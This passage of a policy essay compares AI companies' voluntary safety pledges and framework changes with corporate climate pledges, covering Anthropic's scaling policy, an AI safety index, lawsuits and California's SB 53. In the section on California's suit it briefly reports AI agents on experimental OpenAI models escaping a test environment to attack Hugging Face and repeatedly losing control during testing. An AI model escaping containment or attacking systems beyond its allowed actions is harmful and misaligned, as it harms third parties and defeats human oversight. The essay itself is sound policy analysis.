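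When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and the existing evaluations of that model applied. When asked again, Google added that it had done "additional safety evaluations", which confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a document describing a model and its test results. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model, and that the public had therefore been using a frontier model for seven days before Google announced it.

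Google's first answer, even if true, does not settle the matter, because the promise depends on how much performance improves and not on the underlying model. The second answer might settle it, because the wording Gallagher quotes requires Google to evaluate the model but does not mention publishing the results. If Google ran proper tests before the launch, it may have kept its promise and only explained itself badly. But if Gallagher's inference is right, Google told the public that an old safety evaluation covered a new model, which would be a clear case of safety-washing. The one-week gap is suggestive but does not prove which model was running.

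### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic's case differs because the company announced what it was doing. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards to keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, removed that pause commitment.

Anthropic's old promise always had an exception, set out in a footnote. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces the exception through the earlier versions of the policy. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent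 safeguards.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold. It had hoped that reaching thresholds would prompt governments to act, but US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards that later models would need. Anthropic cited a RAND report's judgement that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. In the new policy, Anthropic also argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace.

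Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave a more revealing reason. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since admitting to a dangerous capability could have forced a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. But his account suggests that a strict promise can encourage safety-washing when the company that made it also decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities.

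Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. It also promised a risk report every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally. It kept its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. An outside expert must review a risk report if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted it so heavily that readers could not judge its conclusions. Williams and Freund value the added openness but point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress.

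Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version as of 8 July 2026, still commits Anthropic to delaying development, but only under conditions that depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Neither commitment covers a close race against careless rivals, the situation that most worries many critics. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

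The new system has already produced some uncomfortable disclosures. The August 2026 risk report revealed that Anthropic had left its bioweapon filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). A company that cared only about looking safe would have been tempted to omit this disclosure.

The same report said that AI progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, the level at which Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research applies. METR, which saw an unredacted version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated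 a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. METR also thought that the public version understated the acceleration.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Under the new policy, meeting the threshold leads to security projects, closer monitoring of AI development and external review, but no automatic pause. The statement gives Karnofsky's argument some support, since Anthropic might have been under pressure to deny meeting the threshold if a pause could follow. But Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom, and outsiders cannot see enough of the forecasts to check the decision.

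On 30 November, Anthropic nonetheless paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei, 2026). The company evidently still acted cautiously after dropping its promise, but it never promised this pause, so nobody outside Anthropic can hold it to one.

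The February change is hard to call safety-washing, because Anthropic published both the new text and its reasons. The more serious charge is that Anthropic had earlier given the impression that the policy was binding. In the comments on Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), one critic recalled Anthropic employees describing it that way more than a dozen times. Another said that people had made career decisions based on that promise. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected fundamental changes to such a new kind of policy, and that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. Williams and Freund came to view version 3.0 fairly favourably, but they think Anthropic let people believe the earlier commitment was more binding than it was. If they are right, the old policy fits the definition of safety-washing better than the new one does, whether or not anyone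 at Anthropic intended to mislead.

Gallagher recalls Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicting in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They argued that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for frontier models would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns. Anthropic did drop its pause commitment, as they had predicted, but it kept its existing safeguards and blamed competitors and governments for the change, not investors. Even METR, which helped develop these policies, had warned in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (METR, 2023) that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

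### The Summer 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. The index covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence up to 3 June 2026. Each decided how much weight to give each indicator and graded every company in every area, and the institute averaged the grades.

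| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

No company earned better than a D+ for "existential safety", which means preparation for AI that could escape human control. The experts also found that the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI reassured the public in ways that did not match how their companies behaved commercially or what the companies said about legislation, which is close to an accusation of safety-washing. They found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to the decision whether to release a model, which is consistent with what happened to its limit on lying.

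Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One of the seven reviewers is the president of Encode, the group whose lawyer criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. The institute's lack of neutrality matters more for the letter grades, which depend on the reviewers' judgement, than for the finding about pause commitments, which anyone can check against the published policies.

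Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models like its own. Customers can download these models and add whatever safety controls they need, and Mistral argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe is itself a risk. People have long disagreed about what safety means, and a reviewer more worried about concentrated power might well have graded Mistral higher. But the Future of Life Institute also marked the company down for not publishing a safety framework, which Mistral had promised to do at Seoul and could do without closing its models.

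## How far the climate record is a guide to AI

The climate record supports a warning about AI that rests on four premises:

1. A company gains from announcing a promise and loses little by breaking it.
2. Outsiders cannot check whether the company is keeping the promise.
3. The promise costs more to keep when rivals do not make or keep one like it.
4. The company can rewrite the promise whenever it wants to.

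If all four are true, AI companies will keep unenforced safety promises only while doing so is cheap. This can happen without bad faith, since a company could sincerely make a promise in 2024 and find in 2026 that keeping it means losing customers to a less careful rival. Companies may still keep some promises, such as publishing a safety framework, which costs little compared with holding back a finished model.

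### Whether breaking a promise costs anything

Firms that missed their 2020 emissions targets suffered no significant penalty overall, and the AI companies that never published the safety framework they had promised at Seoul faced no formal penalty. It is hard to measure how much reputation an AI company gains from a promise, because there are too few AI companies for the statistical comparisons that researchers made with emissions targets.

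A company can still be taken to court over a voluntary promise if the promise misleads customers. On 23 October 2025 the Paris Judicial Court (2025) found that the oil company TotalEnergies had misled customers by advertising its "ambition" to be carbon neutral by 2050 and a major player in the energy transition. Columbia Law School's *Greenwashing on Trial* (2025) describes two of the company's defences, both of which an AI company might well try: that an ambition is not a commitment, and that carbon neutrality has no agreed definition for companies. The court held that consumers would understand the ambition as a concrete commitment. It took its definition of carbon neutrality from the Paris Agreement and the reports of the UN's climate science panel, which TotalEnergies itself kept citing. The court ruled that TotalEnergies should have told customers what its claim assumed, but did not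 judge whether the company's plan was credible.

The campaigners' victory was narrow. Jones Day, the law firm that defended TotalEnergies, reports in *Paris Judicial Court Dismisses Most of NGOs' Claims Against TotalEnergies* (2025) that the court found three of the 44 challenged communications misleading. The court dismissed complaints about corporate communications that were not directly selling anything. TotalEnergies had to pay €39,000 in compensation and costs, and according to Insurance Journal's *French Court Penalizes TotalEnergies for Deceptive Greenwashing Claims* (2025), it faced up to €20,000 a day if it did not correct its website. A safety framework on an AI company's corporate site is more like the communications the court left alone than an advertisement, so a court applying this reasoning might penalize misleading claims on a chatbot's sales page but not those in the framework.

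California has gone further in a suit against OpenAI that relies directly on the company's own assurances. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI made misleading public statements that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

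California's suit against OpenAI uses the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than any AI safety pledge. Under these laws, the state needs to show only that OpenAI described its conduct falsely or endangered the public, whether or not its promises were binding. According to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. If California wins, breaking a safety promise will look much more expensive than missing an emissions target did. Companies may also start describing their safeguards in vaguer terms.

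### What outsiders can check

Emissions can be measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide, but AI safety has no comparable unit. A company can publish the number of tests it ran, but a model that passes ten tests is not twice as safe as one that passes five. Emissions figures can also be unclear. *Google's exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat* (Joshi, 2026) reports that Meta's emissions for 2025 were either 11.8 or 21.7 million tonnes, depending on the accounting method, and that Amazon stopped disclosing its electricity use a few years ago. Still, either of Meta's figures shows roughly how far the company is from zero.

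Even a government with legal powers may struggle to find out what happened in an AI incident. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents, and that it answered subpoenas with little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

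The UN expert group wanted independent verification, and the nearest AI equivalent is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and he wants the law to require them at every frontier company. They could see much that published documents leave out, but a company can end the arrangement as long as it is voluntary.

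### The cost of acting alone

Competitive pressure was one of the UN expert group's main reasons for wanting regulation, and OpenAI's recent change of position suggests that AI companies face the same pressure. At Seoul, OpenAI promised to publish and follow a safety framework. In 2025 it lobbied against SB 53, which required roughly the same thing, so it would have failed the UN expert group's test that lobbying should match pledges. Its public letter to the governor warned that small firms could not absorb the costs of state rules. That is a weak objection to SB 53's framework requirement, which applies only to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million.

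In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the same law. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted the law to make companies monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and meet stricter cybersecurity requirements. OpenAI was already taking such measures, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said the new rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but might also be necessary. Both motives fit the premise, because a company that has to bear a cost has good reason to want its rivals to bear it too.

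Amodei argues that competition can also raise standards. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices spread because employees and customers prefer them. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, accepts that this happens but doubts that the benefit outweighs the harm. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that Anthropic also speeds up the race to build superintelligence, and that even its own standards are far too low. The recruiting effect probably works best for practices that are visible and fairly cheap, and it did not lead other companies to retain their pause commitments.

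Anthropic has nonetheless accepted a real delay on its own. Amodei announced on 30 November that it had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says the time will go mainly towards protecting the model's weights and improving its alignment, and that no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

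The delay may matter much more to Anthropic than to the world. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks the model behind this figure slightly understates the effect. The figure is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland expects a longer delay from a waiting period before a company may use a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks if the policy stayed in place throughout AI's rapid acceleration. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by about two months.

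Additionality is a problem here as well. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay might be safety-washing, since Anthropic could have planned to spend those weeks refining models it had already pretrained. Another reader thought an employee would expose a fake pause. Investors did not seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly as the shares had recently fallen below their initial price, but it does not suggest that investors punish every act of restraint. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

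### Antitrust law and joint promises

Companies could avoid the disadvantage of acting alone by slowing down together, but competition law makes this risky. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. According to Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had publicly agreed by that night. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

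The accusation resembles the "climate cartel" claims that Republican-led states and members of Congress made against banks and fund managers, but the AI suit comes from customers. It also concerns public statements, whereas the climate alliances had membership lists and written commitments, so the plaintiffs may find it harder to prove that an agreement existed. The climate alliances also show that antitrust claims can do damage before any court rules on them, because members can leave. Anthropic's training delay carries less antitrust risk because the company decided on it alone. A legal requirement to slow down would avoid the problem more reliably, since companies would not need an agreement with each other.

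### Companies that made both kinds of promise

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed both sets of AI commitments and also have ambitious climate targets. Their AI data centres are now making those targets much harder to meet.

| Company | Climate target | Latest change in reported emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Halve emissions by 2030 | Up 82% since 2019, including over 18% in the latest year |
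| Amazon | Carbon neutral by 2040 | Up 58% since 2019, including over 16% in the latest year |
| Meta | Net zero by 2030 | Up 45% in 2025 |
| Microsoft | Carbon negative by 2030 | Up 23.4% between 2020 and fiscal 2024 |

The figures for Google and Amazon come from Hürriyet Daily News' *AI race weakens climate pledges at Google, Amazon*, which adds that both companies now emit more per dollar of revenue than a year earlier. On these figures, Google would have to cut its emissions by nearly three-quarters in five years. According to Joshi, its electricity use rose from 31 to 43 terawatt-hours in 2025. Microsoft's figure, from its 2025 sustainability report, is older than the others and probably misses much of the recent building boom.

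The companies are fairly open about the cause. Google acknowledged that its footprint had grown with AI and said it was working to limit the impact (NRK, *Google har auka klimagassutsleppa med 81 prosent sidan 2019*, 2026). Microsoft also pointed to the growth of AI and cloud computing. Meta's AI business has grown faster than the company expected when it made its pledges at the start of the decade (Clancy, *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset*, 2026).

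Meta has gone furthest in reconsidering its pledge. In its November 2026 sustainability report, executives wrote that they were re-evaluating their timelines, "including the 2030 timeframe for our net zero emissions goal" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Meta Rethinks Its 2030 Net-Zero Goal*). *Meta rethinks its 2030 climate goal as AI emissions soar* (Barrett, 2026) notes that the company did not say what it might change or when it would decide. Announcing the review is more honest than quietly dropping a target, but the public no longer knows what Meta is promising.

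None of these deadlines has passed, and rising emissions do not prove that the pledges were useless. Meta's lower figure of 11.8 million tonnes reflects clean-energy purchases and credits that the company might not have bought without a target. All four companies have also published AI safety frameworks, so the evidence does not show that they treat every promise carelessly. It suggests that a promise becomes harder to keep when it interferes with building AI, and a promise to pause a dangerous model would interfere far more directly than a climate target does.

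Companies sometimes have good reasons to rewrite promises. A forecast can turn out wrong, and an AI company may discover that one of its tests does not measure the danger it was meant to. But most of the changes Zhu found in AI companies' frameworks weakened or removed a commitment. If companies were only correcting mistakes, more of the changes would probably have strengthened or added commitments.

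### From pledges to law

Weak promises may still be useful if they make it easier to pass strong laws, and this has happened faster in AI than in many areas of climate policy. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, sixteen months after the Seoul summit. Gallagher explains that lawmakers built such laws around the companies' own safety frameworks because they could not have passed anything without working with the industry's existing approach. The companies had already written these frameworks, so they could hardly argue that the requirement was impossible to meet.

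SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including AI-assisted weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade human control. Developers must also describe how they protect their models from theft. If unauthorised access or loss of control causes injury or damage, they must tell the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer may still rewrite its framework, but it must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days.

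The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was nearing $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, it would earn $1 million in about 26 minutes. New York's RAISE Act also requires frontier developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI imposes similar duties on companies that choose to sign it. The code is one way to comply with the EU AI Act, which binds companies whether or not they sign. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

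Even a large fine has little effect if companies can satisfy the law with an undemanding document. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Gallagher calls the legal document significantly thinner because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. She argues that an auditor would probably find Anthropic compliant because the framework is easy to follow.

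Companies would have a reason to promise less if every voluntary commitment became legally enforceable, which is an argument for keeping a company's voluntary policy separate from its legally enforceable one. But the separation did not protect Anthropic's stronger promise for long, since the company weakened its voluntary policy only weeks after the law took effect.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, considers SB 53's flexibility a strength because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to know the best standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators should not write technical standards, but does not want companies to write their own either. She points to US accounting, where an independent board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. The UN expert group's call for regulation faces the same difficulty, because turning a voluntary promise into law solves the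 problem of enforcement, but someone other than the company still has to decide what the promise should contain.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Climate change has billions of emitters, while only a handful of companies build frontier models. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate professional, suggests that this could make AI the easier problem to manage. A regulator can send inspectors to so few companies, and a few governments could cover nearly all of them. But small numbers also make each failure more serious. If one company in five keeps its emissions promise, its cuts still help whatever the others do, but four careful AI developers cannot undo the harm if a fifth releases a model that helps someone start a pandemic.

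AI companies also have to act on their promises much sooner. A company has to apply its safety framework each time it develops or releases a major model, so outsiders can check whether it keeps its word far more often than they can with a pledge for 2050. Researchers published their study of the 2020 emissions targets in 2025, but xAI's limit on lying failed its first test within a week.

The speed of AI development leaves less time to correct mistakes. According to an essay in Resources, the magazine of an environmental economics institute, the greatest climate risks are decades or centuries away, while some AI experts warn of catastrophe within several years. Voluntary climate pledges could fail for a decade and still leave governments time to regulate, though the delay would do serious harm, whereas governments may not have a decade to spare if voluntary AI commitments fail.

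Incidents can speed up learning, but *Notes from the other existential risk* warns that climate disasters have rarely produced changes in proportion to the problem, because attention soon moves on. The response to the Hugging Face attack has been mixed. OpenAI asked for a stronger law within about a month and California sued within four months, but a comprehensive federal bill was still before Congress in mid-November, even though OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.
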